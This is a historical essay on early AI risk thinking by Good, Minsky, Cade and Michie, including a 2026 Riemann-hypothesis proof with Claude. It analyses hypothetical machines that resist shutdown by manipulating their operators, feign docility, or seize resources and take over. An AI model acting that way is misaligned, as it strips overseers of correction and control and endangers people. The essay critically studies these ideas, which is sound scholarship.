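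Good expected the machines to communicate so closely that whether they counted as several or one would be a matter of definition. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. He thought that if the first two were American and Russian, they would presumably hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together.

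The joke raises a serious problem, because the machines decide to merge without needing either government's consent. To Washington or Moscow, it would look as if the country's most powerful machine had defected. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published four years later, the American and Soviet defence computers do link up, and they then rule the world by threatening it with missiles. Good wanted the United Nations to control the single machine, but it is unclear from his story how it would gain that control.

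Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would still be extremely useful for finding information and would write uninspired poetry very quickly. He thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

### The long paper around a short passage

Good's 1965 paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, which he drafted in April 1963, made the argument famous. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that such a machine could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile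 enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

These sentences make up one paragraph in a four-page section on what such a machine would be worth. The paper runs to about fifty pages before its references, and nearly all the rest of it is about how brains remember things and represent meaning. The longest section, at twenty pages, is about groups of nerve cells.

The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to an assembly of cells that have come to fire together. Good added smaller groups, which he called subassemblies. When an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for a while and make related assemblies more likely to fire next. He used this to explain how one thought leads to another, and he suggested that the meaning of a sentence lies in the subassemblies it leaves active.

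Good argued that storing meanings saves space in the brain. Suppose a person could express each idea in 100 different sentences, and the brain stored the sentences instead of the ideas. It would need 100 times as many entries. Linking two ideas would take 10,000 links instead of one, because each sentence for the first idea would have to be linked to each sentence for the second. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would also have to store meanings. He thought its designers would not need to solve every problem about meaning first, because a large artificial neural network could learn much of it from reward and punishment, as a child does.

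Good proposed that each connection in the network should have a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection that had contributed to a success would have a small chance of moving up a step, and one that had been idle for some time would have a small chance of moving down. His guess that the components might communicate by tiny radio transmitters was a poor one, but he was right to expect that large neural networks trained partly by reward would become a leading route to machine intelligence. Samuel had already dismissed such networks as impractical. The paper's list of contents has no section on keeping the machine docile.

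Good borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Using this amount as a unit, he valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million keynes, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the project would be worth its cost even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

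This calculation counts only the good outcome, although Good had just written that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain and that the human race might become redundant. Suppose a bad outcome would cost a megakeynes, as much as a good one would bring. If q is the chance that a working machine turns out well,

expected value of a working machine = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 megakeynes.

If the probability q that the machine turns out well is 0.6, the machine is worth 0.2 megakeynes, and the building cost hardly matters. If q is 0.4, it is worth minus 0.2 megakeynes, and nobody should build it even if it is free. The case for the project therefore depends almost entirely on q, which the paper does not estimate.

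### The argument step by step

Good's paragraph is short enough to set out as numbered steps.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine does it far better than any person.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same in turn.
4. The improvements come fast enough, and are large enough, to leave human intelligence far behind.
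5. People then need to invent nothing more, provided that the first machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument depends on people being able to build an ultraintelligent machine, which his definition of one does not show. He supported this step in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in August 1962 that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost, but he gave no reason for that figure.

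The 1962 chapter gives better reasons to think that human intelligence is not a natural maximum. Good pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and spent only about a million of them on human beings, so most of the difficulty may lie well below the human level. He also considered whether a larger brain might be unmanageable, like a business or country that is too large, and become "mentally unbalanced". He preferred the explanation that human brains aren't larger because a much bigger head would make people top-heavy, a problem machines don't have. This is a fairly strong case, though it gives little indication of how much it would take to exceed human intelligence.

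Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was hopeless at poetry and law but excellent at designing computers could still start the process. A list of things that machines do badly is therefore reassuring only if it includes designing machines.

Design is an intellectual activity, as Good claimed, but building a better machine also requires making parts, running experiments and waiting for results. A cleverer designer may need fewer experiments, but it will probably still need some. An editor of the 1962 book added a note to Good's chapter suggesting that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good machine for a long time. His example was psychical research, where a simpler explanation for the lack of progress is that psychic phenomena don't exist, but his general point is reasonable.

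It is not obvious that a machine better than people at design could design something better than itself. Good does not fill this gap, but it can be filled. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so if it is a much better designer than they are and has similar tools, it ought to be able to improve on its own design. The same reasoning applies to its successor. This part of the argument holds up well unless the first machine is already close to the best possible.

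Good's reasoning does not establish how large each improvement would be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some measure of ability, the first redesign adds 20 points, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The scores are then 120, 130, 135, 137.5 and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 140. Good's "explosion" would happen only if the gains stayed large, which he simply assumed.

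### How fast could it go?

The time between redesigns matters as much as the gain. Suppose the first redesign takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because a better designer is doing the work. The total is

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 ÷ (1 − ½) = 48 months,

however many redesigns there are. Now suppose that each redesign takes 20% longer than the last, because the easy improvements come first. The total then has no upper limit, and progress slows down even though every designer is better than the one before.

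| Redesign | Months elapsed if each takes half as long | Months elapsed if each takes 20% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 42 | 87.4 |
| 4 | 45 | 128.8 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 178.6 |
| 10 | 47.95 | 623 |

Ten redesigns take less than four years in one case and almost 52 years in the other, and it is impossible to tell from Good's paragraph which to expect. He assumed that better designers work faster, which is plausible, but they also face harder problems because their predecessors have already made the obvious improvements. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, starts from Good's paragraph. He treats it as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, and describes it as an open problem.

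The case with the 48-month limit could not continue for long. By the twentieth redesign, the machine would have about two minutes to design, build and test its successor. If no redesign can take less than a month, the first five still take 46.5 months, and after that there is one a month. If each redesign raised ability by 10%, ability would then roughly triple every year. That growth is far from infinite, but machines would still quickly surpass people.

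The speed of the redesigns also does not determine how much the machine improves overall. If each redesign took half as long as the last and gained half as much, all of them would be finished within 48 months, and the machine in the earlier example would end up less than 40% better than it started. If each took 20% longer than the last but multiplied ability by 1.5, reaching the tenth would take half a century, and ability would then be about 58 times its starting level. Only the second case would leave people far behind, and they would have decades to react.

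These sums assume that a machine does each redesign alone. Good expected that, until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in a close, "symbiotic" relationship. In such a partnership, an unreliable machine could still do much of the work, because a person would check each step. Working alone, a machine that completes half of its tasks would finish a chain of five, each depending on the last, only about 3% of the time.

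As machines take over more of the work of research, most of the acceleration comes only when people have very little left to do. Suppose machines did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before. Research would then go 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. If machines did 90% of the work, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. This is a simplification, because some kinds of work can go on at the same time, but it suggests that a modest speed-up at first is weak evidence against a much larger one later.

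In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, and he was wrong. His mistake is a reason to distrust his timing and anyone else's confident schedule, but it is little evidence about whether the process of machines designing better machines would accelerate once it began.

### Who holds the switch?

The only safeguard in Good's 1965 paragraph is the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This condition is strange, because people can rely on the machine's answer only if it is willing to tell them the truth, and if it is, they already have much of the control they need.

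The advice could still be useful, because people can often check a solution they could not have found, as a student can follow a proof. A machine that is docile now might also help them control its successors, which may not be docile. But Good does not explain how to tell whether the machine is docile before asking its advice, and a clever machine that wanted to seem docile would presumably give reassuring advice.

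Five years later, Good (1970) returned to the subject of control in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. He reviewed the history of computers, divided them into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived, and predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries.

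lukeprog quotes the paper's passage on switching off the power, which Good thought would not be as simple as people supposed. The machine could recommend who its operators should be and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, just as they should with politicians.

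Turing had mentioned that turning off the power might preserve human control, and Wiener had warned that people might not know when to do it. Good added that the people at the switch might be working for the machine. His story is persuasive because the early steps look harmless. The computer recommends good pay for its own operators, and its employers may well agree.

The later steps are less convincing. Somebody would have to approve replacing every operator with a robot, and having people executed takes a great deal of power. The plan works only if people are used to following the machine's recommendations without question, so it depends on people giving up control as much as on the machine's cunning. The passage also doesn't explain why the machine would resist being switched off. A machine with almost any task has a reason to stay on, because it cannot finish the task once it is off.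 Staying on would then be an instrumental goal, and Good's argument would work even for a machine that cared nothing about itself.

In the same paper he considered what would be lost if machines replaced people entirely. If machines cannot be conscious, their society might go on in a complex and interesting way with nobody aware of it. He called this a "zombie world" and gave it a utility of zero. He thought that many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, had a utility below zero, and that a zombie world would be preferable to them. Zero is still far below the value of a world in which most people live well, but the comparison shows that Good did not regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome.

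Good was the only one of the early writers to propose an organisation to deal with the dangers. He argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving early justified attention, because the repercussions would be so enormous. He hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards". A 1972 conference took up his argument, but the thorough discussion had not happened by 1980.

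In 1982 Good considered what an ethical machine should value. He observed that philosophers had not settled their problems in 2,500 years and that engineers might not be able to wait. In another passage that lukeprog quotes, he said that one approach "that cannot be ruled out" is to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems.

Good's proposal has the same weakness as asking the machine how to control it. In addition, a machine might work out correctly what people ought to do and have no inclination to do it, as a person can know that a promise is binding and still break it. Its builders would have to give it some aims before it answered the question, and those aims would determine what it did with the answer. The proposal might produce a useful adviser on ethics, but it would not by itself produce an ethical machine. Good's wording is modest,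 and he does not say that the approach is safe.

### "Survival" or "extinction"?

Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He does not say in the opening what threatens human survival, and he hardly defends the claim. His closest attempts are a remark that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and a hope that it might solve social problems as well as create them.

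James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who interviewed Good's friends after his death, thinks Good had in mind dangers such as the nuclear arms race. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat connects this with Good's war work at Bletchley Park, where Good helped run some of the first electronic computers and saw machines help defeat a mortal threat. This is partly Barrat's guess, but Good later said he wrote the sentence during the Cold War.

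Good's word "early" makes sense only if a danger is close. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, argued in 1988 that people had little choice but to build intelligent machines, because sooner or later a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive and only a more capable civilisation could deal with it. That is a reason to build them eventually, but not necessarily soon. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 10,000 per century, waiting a century would reduce the chance of survival by one hundredth of a percentage point. Raising the chance that the machine turned out well by one percentage point would matter about a hundred times as much. The case for hurrying was much stronger in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, when many people thought nuclear war likely within their lifetimes.

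Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. Nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat prints, Good quotes the opening of his 1965 paper and writes that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He says that, because of international competition, people cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and adds that "we are lemmings".

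The word used is "suspects", which is weaker than certainty. The text comes from Barrat's extract, which contains slips, such as a birth date of 1915, a year too early. But Barrat quotes a document directly, and Pendleton had told him about Good's change of mind before she found it. The opening of a reprint issued in 2005 by Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, still has "survival". Reprints usually keep the original words, so this is not evidence that he had changed his mind back.

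Good's views changed a little less than Barrat suggests. Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist and describes the biography as a U-turn, but Good had mentioned extermination in 1958, had said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and in 1970 had imagined it executing its opponents. His view of the odds and of competition between countries did change. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to make peace by joining together, but by 1998 he thought rivalry would stop anyone from holding the machines back.

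C. Maxwell Cade had set out the reasoning in a 1966 passage included in lukeprog's timeline. Cade argued that a government would make its machine less useful if it restricted what the machine could know, but would effectively hand over control if it didn't. But a country led by a superior machine would soon dominate the others, so somebody would build one. Each government might prefer that nobody build such a machine and still want to build one before the others did.

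Cade's argument is strong if building the machine first brings control of the world. It is much weaker if the machine is likely to escape from whoever builds it, because then the first to build it would lose too, and governments that understood this would have a reason to agree on limits. Good's comparison with lemmings suggests that he did not expect them to understand it in time. In 1970 he had asked for an association and ten years of discussion, but in the 1998 passage he proposes nothing.

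## What did Minsky say about the risk, and how worried was he?

Marvin Minsky seems to have been hopeful and fearful at the same time, whereas Good moved from hope to fear over thirty years. In 1984 Minsky warned that a small design mistake could lead powerful machines to put their own goals first. Ten years later he wrote cheerfully that robots would inherit the Earth. Writers on AI risk also credit him with a story about a machine that takes over the planet to prove a theorem, but the story is hard to find in anything he wrote.

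### The afterword to *True Names*

Minsky's fullest statement about the risk is his afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names* (1981), a short novel about hackers who move through the world's computer network as if it were a magical land. Federal agents force one of them to hunt the Mailman, an unknown figure who has been quietly altering the programs that run much of the government and who turns out to be a program.

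Minsky's afterword almost certainly dates from 1984, although *StillTrueNames*, a reader's notes on a 2001 reprint, dates it to 1983. His copyright is from 1984, and Bluejay Books, which first printed the edition that November, said he had written the essay especially for it. He also mentions the Macintosh, which Apple launched in January 1984. His computer file, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984), is dated 1 October. It seems to be a reworking for his next book, so he had probably finished the printed version a little earlier.

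Most of the essay is about how people use things they do not understand, including their own minds. A driver steers a car without knowing how the engine works, and Minsky expected people to program computers the same way. They would state what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He thought this would bring some very serious risks.

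One problem is self-deception. People like to say they know what they want but cannot quite express it. Minsky replies that this assumes an inner self with pure and unmixed wishes, and "we simply aren't made that way". He believed a mind is a society of many parts with different jobs and purposes. In a later web version, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, he added that "our goals themselves are ambiguous".

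This goes further than Wiener, who told people to make sure they gave a machine the purpose they really desired. If Minsky is right, they may have no such purpose. Suppose a man asks for a plan that will give him a higher income and more time with his children. Beyond some point he can only get more of one by giving up some of the other, and he may never have decided how much of each he wants. A machine that understood him perfectly would still have to choose for him. Human advisers usually deal with the same difficulty by offering several plans and watching how the client reacts, which works as long as the client sees the plans before anyone carries them out.

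Minsky also warns against letting a servant, whether or not it is a program, choose the means. The more methods it can use, the more room there is for accidents, and people may learn too late that it misinterpreted their goal, "perhaps even maliciously". But a capable servant is useful mostly because it can choose its own methods. An owner who dictated every step would be safer but would do much of the work himself. To illustrate the danger, Minsky cites Faust and two tales of wishes granted literally that Wiener had used, without mentioning Wiener.

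Minsky says the ultimate risk comes when "greedy, lazy, master-minds" build programs that pursue goals and make themselves increasingly powerful. They will do it partly for the power and partly to avoid the effort of working out what they want. He suggests that anyone given three wishes would first ask the genie what to wish for. With machines this powerful, he says, it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for them to place their goals ahead of human ones.

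Minsky supports this with fiction: the overprotective robots of *With Folded Hands*, the defence computer in *Colossus*, the spaceship computer HAL from *2001*, and the Mailman. The stories illustrate his concern, but they do not show that a slight accident would be enough. He could have argued that small errors accumulate when a program keeps rewriting itself. If each revision had a 99% chance of leaving the original goal intact, the goal would survive 100 revisions with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.99% per revision, the probability would be about 99%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how reliable the revisions are, which nobody in 1984 could have said. A capable program would also have a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because a successor with a different goal would not finish the job. That would make drift less likely, but it would also preserve any mistake its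 makers had built in.

Minsky spends three paragraphs on these risks and proposes no safeguards. He then turns to whether a person could live on as a simulation inside a computer, which plainly interests him more. But he kept the passage on risk when he revised the essay. He reordered the risks and added "as it were" to the remark about the machines' goals, and the mention of a slight accident appears in every version.

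### The machine that wanted a proof

The Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* credits Minsky with suggesting that an AI designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers that would help. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians care about it because it controls how closely the count of prime numbers follows a known estimate.

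The story depends on the difference between final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to achieve them. Nobody in the story gives the machine a desire for power, but it acquires one in a few steps.

1. The machine's only final goal is a proof. Nothing else counts for or against a plan, including what happens to people.
2. With more computers it would be likelier to find a proof, or would find one sooner.
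3. It therefore has a reason to get more computers.
4. Computers need metal, energy and space, which people are using for other things.
5. People would object and might switch the machine off, and then it would never finish. It therefore has a reason to stop them from interfering.
6. If it can take the resources and keep people away from the switch, it does.

The reasoning applies to almost any difficult task. Later writers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals end up with the same instrumental goals. The reasoning doesn't require the machine to be angry, proud or conscious, so Arthur Samuel's objection that machines have no will of their own doesn't refute it.

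A little arithmetic shows where the danger enters. Suppose each computer, working independently, has a chance q of finding a proof within a year. With n computers, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q is 0.001, then 1,000 computers give a 63% chance of success, 5,000 give 99.3% and 10,000 give 99.995%. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so a machine with no penalty for using computers can always improve its chance by adding more. If the designers instead subtract one ten-thousandth of the proof's value for each computer used, the machine will stop at about 2,300 computers. Its chance of success is then 90%, and the expected gain from another computer would be smaller than the penalty.

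A small penalty is enough to restrain this machine, which suggests that the problem is a goal that gives no weight to what other people lose. But the designers have to penalize the right thing. A penalty for using computers would not discourage the machine from stealing electricity or tricking people into running its calculations for them.

The theorem is also an odd choice of goal for a story about unlimited demand for resources, because the machine could stop once it had a proof. In the better-known version, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible can always make another. Defenders of the Riemann story answer that the machine could never be completely sure of its proof and would keep checking. This is true but a rather weak defense, since checking a proof takes much less computation than finding one, and a machine that had checked its work a thousand times would gain almost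 nothing by taking over a planet. The story is more convincing about the period before the machine finds a proof.

### Did Minsky say it?

Wikipedia states the attribution as fact and cites the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which says only that Minsky "once suggested" the idea and does not say where. The story was circulating by 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI*. Some people who repeat it call Minsky only its possible source.

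Neither the printed afterword nor its revised web version mentions the Riemann hypothesis or any machine that gathers resources. Minsky did talk about instrumental goals in other contexts. *MarvinMinskySpeaks* (2024), a web page of extracts from an after-dinner speech he gave in 1985, quotes him asking, "What happens if you have a goal? You make subgoals." Each subgoal then leads to more. He was explaining how a brain organises its work, and he did not present this as a hazard. In the afterword he remarks that people seek knowledge for what it lets them do, and that they may first need "yet more and more knowledge", which resembles the Riemann story but concerns people rather than machines.

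Minsky quite plausibly told the Riemann story in a lecture or in conversation. He was a mathematician by training, he liked startling examples, and the idea is close to things he did write. But the evidence is hearsay, so a careful writer should say only that the story is "attributed to Minsky". The attribution matters somewhat to his place in the history, because without the story he gave no reason why a machine would try to take anything over.

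### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

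A person took part throughout the work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Alpöge says in the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that he steered the work towards a case resembling a simpler "toy setting", and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

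The project took no resources except those Anthropic chose to spend on it. An earlier attempt, in which Anthropic asked Claude to settle the hypothesis itself, is in some ways more telling because it failed. Claude reached only a partial result. The machine in the story would then have looked for more computers, but Claude offered to write up the result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

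These events show that a machine can prove the Riemann hypothesis without seizing the Earth. They also make the example look dated. The story works only if the machine is strong enough to overpower humanity but cannot finish the proof with the computers it already has. For a machine that can finish in weeks or months, taking over the world would be a slow and dangerous detour. Mathematical ability arrived before the ability to overpower humanity, so that combination now seems unlikely for this theorem. The story would need a much harder problem, or one that can never be finished.

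The project's safe outcome barely weakens the argument about instrumental goals, because nobody built the machine the argument describes. A proof was not Claude's only final goal, and Alpöge was there to see what it was doing. One safe outcome is weak evidence in any case. Suppose that before the project one forecaster gave it a 10% chance of ending in disaster, another gave it 0.1%, and an onlooker trusted them equally. After the safe outcome, the onlooker should give the pessimist a weight of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or 47%, only slightly less than the original 50%. These numbers support the heading Mowshowitz gave one part of his post, "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You".

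Some people took the proof as bad news. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He feared that the same methods would make AI better at building AI. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, shares this fear. He recalls that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, responded to the suggestion that the problem had merely been easier than people thought. He said the same might turn out to be true of finding better methods for building AI. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that this kind of skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

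All of this concerns what machines can do, whereas the story attributed to Minsky concerns what they would try to do. The theorem in the story is just a harmless-sounding task, and any hard problem would work as well. Yudkowsky says that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign over three decades. Sutherland's remark fits that description, but the Minsky story doesn't. The proof is relevant only to the story's last step, "if it can", a condition that becomes easier to meet if AI that is good at mathematics leads quickly to much more capable AI.

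### Three to eight years

Minsky denied saying the most alarming words about machines attributed to him. In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and soon afterwards have incalculable powers. Darrach also quoted him as saying that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

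Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him, and his own writing supports him on the timing. In a 1967 textbook he had predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". That was far too early, but a generation is much longer than the three years Darrach attributed to him. Darrach knew that the short forecast was unusual, because he wrote that other researchers he consulted thought fifteen years more likely.

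The rest of the quotation sounds much more like him. Minsky had written in Scientific American in September 1966 that a rapid evolution would begin once programs could really improve themselves, and that it was unreasonable to expect machines to come close to human intelligence and then stop. He thought the presence of superior minds would change human life utterly, whether or not people could keep some control over them, "assuming that we would want to". That last phrase is more revealing than the remark about pets, because it suggests he was not sure control was worth keeping. Even if Darrach invented the timetable, Minsky had published the idea of runaway improvement and a possible loss of control under his own name four years earlier.

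### Machines as heirs

He came close to answering that question in "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", an essay in Scientific American in October 1994. The answer was yes, "but they will be our children". Minsky expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies, and eventually of their brains, until they had become machines themselves. To show that this was feasible, he cited an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that people store about two bits of lasting memory a second. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day would collect, in a hundred years,

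2 × 43,200 × 365 × 100 ≈ 3.2 billion bits,

which would fit on a compact disc. The figure covers what a person remembers from experiments with words and pictures, and says little about the machinery that uses the memories, so it makes copying a mind sound easier than it would be.

He had been blunter in conversation. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, describes a day in May 1993 when Minsky told him that people were only "dressed up chimpanzees" and should devote themselves to creating beings smarter than they were. Minsky also said that machines would soon surpass people as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science and not human science, Minsky said, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none, although a former associate had advised him not to use any outrageous remark unless Minsky repeated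 it three times.

The accusation of racism is unfair as an argument. Racism is wrong because people of different races do not differ in anything that could justify treating one group's lives as worth less. The dispute is over whether machines do differ from people in such a way, for instance by having no experiences. Good had at least raised this question, since he thought a world of unconscious machines might be worth nothing.

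The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who thought people had little choice but to build intelligent machines, went further than Minsky. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that machines would work for people for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while humans, their aged parents, "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about their makers.

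Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had helped to propose the Dartmouth workshop, sounded eager. In 1987 he told Omni magazine that he could imagine people becoming to robots what dogs are to people, and that he was rooting for the machines. According to Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman's biography *A Mind at Play* (2017), in 1984 he had set four goals for computers to reach by 2001: win the world chess championship, prove the Riemann hypothesis, have a poem in The New Yorker, and pick stocks very well. He said meeting these goals might begin the "phase-out of the stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race" in favour of a friendlier species. Shannon, who juggled and built comic machines for fun, was probably joking in part, but he made the same joke more than once.

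The best argument for this attitude is the comparison with children. Parents do not usually see it as a tragedy that their children will outlive them and may be cleverer. If thought, curiosity and affection are what make people valuable, it should not matter much whether the beings that have them are made of flesh.

The comparison fails if the machines displace people. Children normally inherit after their parents die, and most people alive have never agreed to have machines as heirs instead of their own descendants. The comparison also assumes that the successors would resemble their makers in the ways that matter. The machine that covered the Earth with computers to prove a theorem would be a dreadful heir, because it would have no curiosity about anything else and nothing to do once it had finished.

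Minsky seems to have looked forward to machine successors while still fearing a careless design, because the design would determine what kind of machine replaced people. He ended the 1994 essay by saying that people owe their minds to everything that struggled and died during evolution, and that they must see that the work does not end in "meaningless waste". He would have had no reason to write that if he didn't mind what kind of machine took over.

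Minsky does not seem to have been very worried, and he had little reason to be, because he thought progress had stalled. In 1993 he told Horgan that he did not consider the AI laboratory he had founded at MIT "a serious research institution at the moment". In 2015, a few months before his death, he complained to MIT Technology Review about how little the field had grown in ten years.

The passage in the afterword is still a warning, because Minsky names a danger and explains how people are likely to bring it on themselves. But he addresses it to builders and asks them to take care. Wiener wanted to keep some decisions away from machines, and Good called for an association to discuss safeguards, but Minsky proposed no such measures. He hoped machines would take first place from humanity, provided they were good enough to deserve it. The same prospect had troubled Butler's Erewhonian and amused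 Turing.

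## What did AI researchers do about the risk in the 1970s?

In 1970, Good called for an association to discuss the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, but nobody founded one. The closest researchers came was a five-day conference in Italy in June 1972. The ten men who took part concluded that the subject needed more time. Few others took up the subject that decade, but in a 1972 poll of the field, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over thought the risk was more than negligible.

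### Sixty-seven computer scientists

Donald Michie, the wartime colleague of Turing and Good who now worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published the poll in Nature. It appears near the end of *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), which is mostly about robots and problem-solving programs. The poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so some of them probably believed in both the risk and the benefit, as Minsky did.

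The poll also asked when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers and puts the median at fifty years, or 2022. That was further off than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, despite early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. Grace suggests that the reputation comes partly from public statements, which tend to be more hopeful than survey answers. The median now looks like a fairly good guess, though people can still argue about whether any present system matches an adult in everything.

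The takeover answers are harder to use. Michie does not report how he chose the 67 or how many of them skipped the question. Even if they had been a random sample and all had answered, "about half" could have meant anything from 38 to 62 per cent of the field. The question set no date, and Michie does not define a takeover. One person might call a 5 per cent chance "substantial", while another might reserve the word for 40 per cent. The timing question apparently offered five answers, so someone who expected to wait 35 years had to round up or down.

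In late 2023, Grace and several colleagues carried out a much larger survey that asked for probabilities instead. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that people had been unable to control the AI, the median was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

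The questions in Michie's 1972 poll and the later one are too different to show whether opinion has changed, even though about half the field seemed worried in each. A takeover by machines that then ran the world well would count in Michie's poll and probably not in the later one. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 5% could reasonably have ticked either "negligible" or "substantial" in 1972. Michie's poll is still good evidence that people in the field knew about the idea and that many took it seriously.

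### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

AI Impacts could not tell whether Michie had run the poll himself. Rosamund Powell, who worked through his papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, found that he had used the same questions at the conference in Italy. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), she says he gave each participant two copies, one for the first day and one for the last.

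Michie spent almost two years arranging the conference with the foundation, which paid for it and lent its villa on Lake Como. John McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Alan Robinson from Syracuse and Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie had invited as a "lay assessor", was the only participant from outside computing. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member, but William Olson, who ran the villa, grouped her with the other wives, and Green's outline does not mention her. Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

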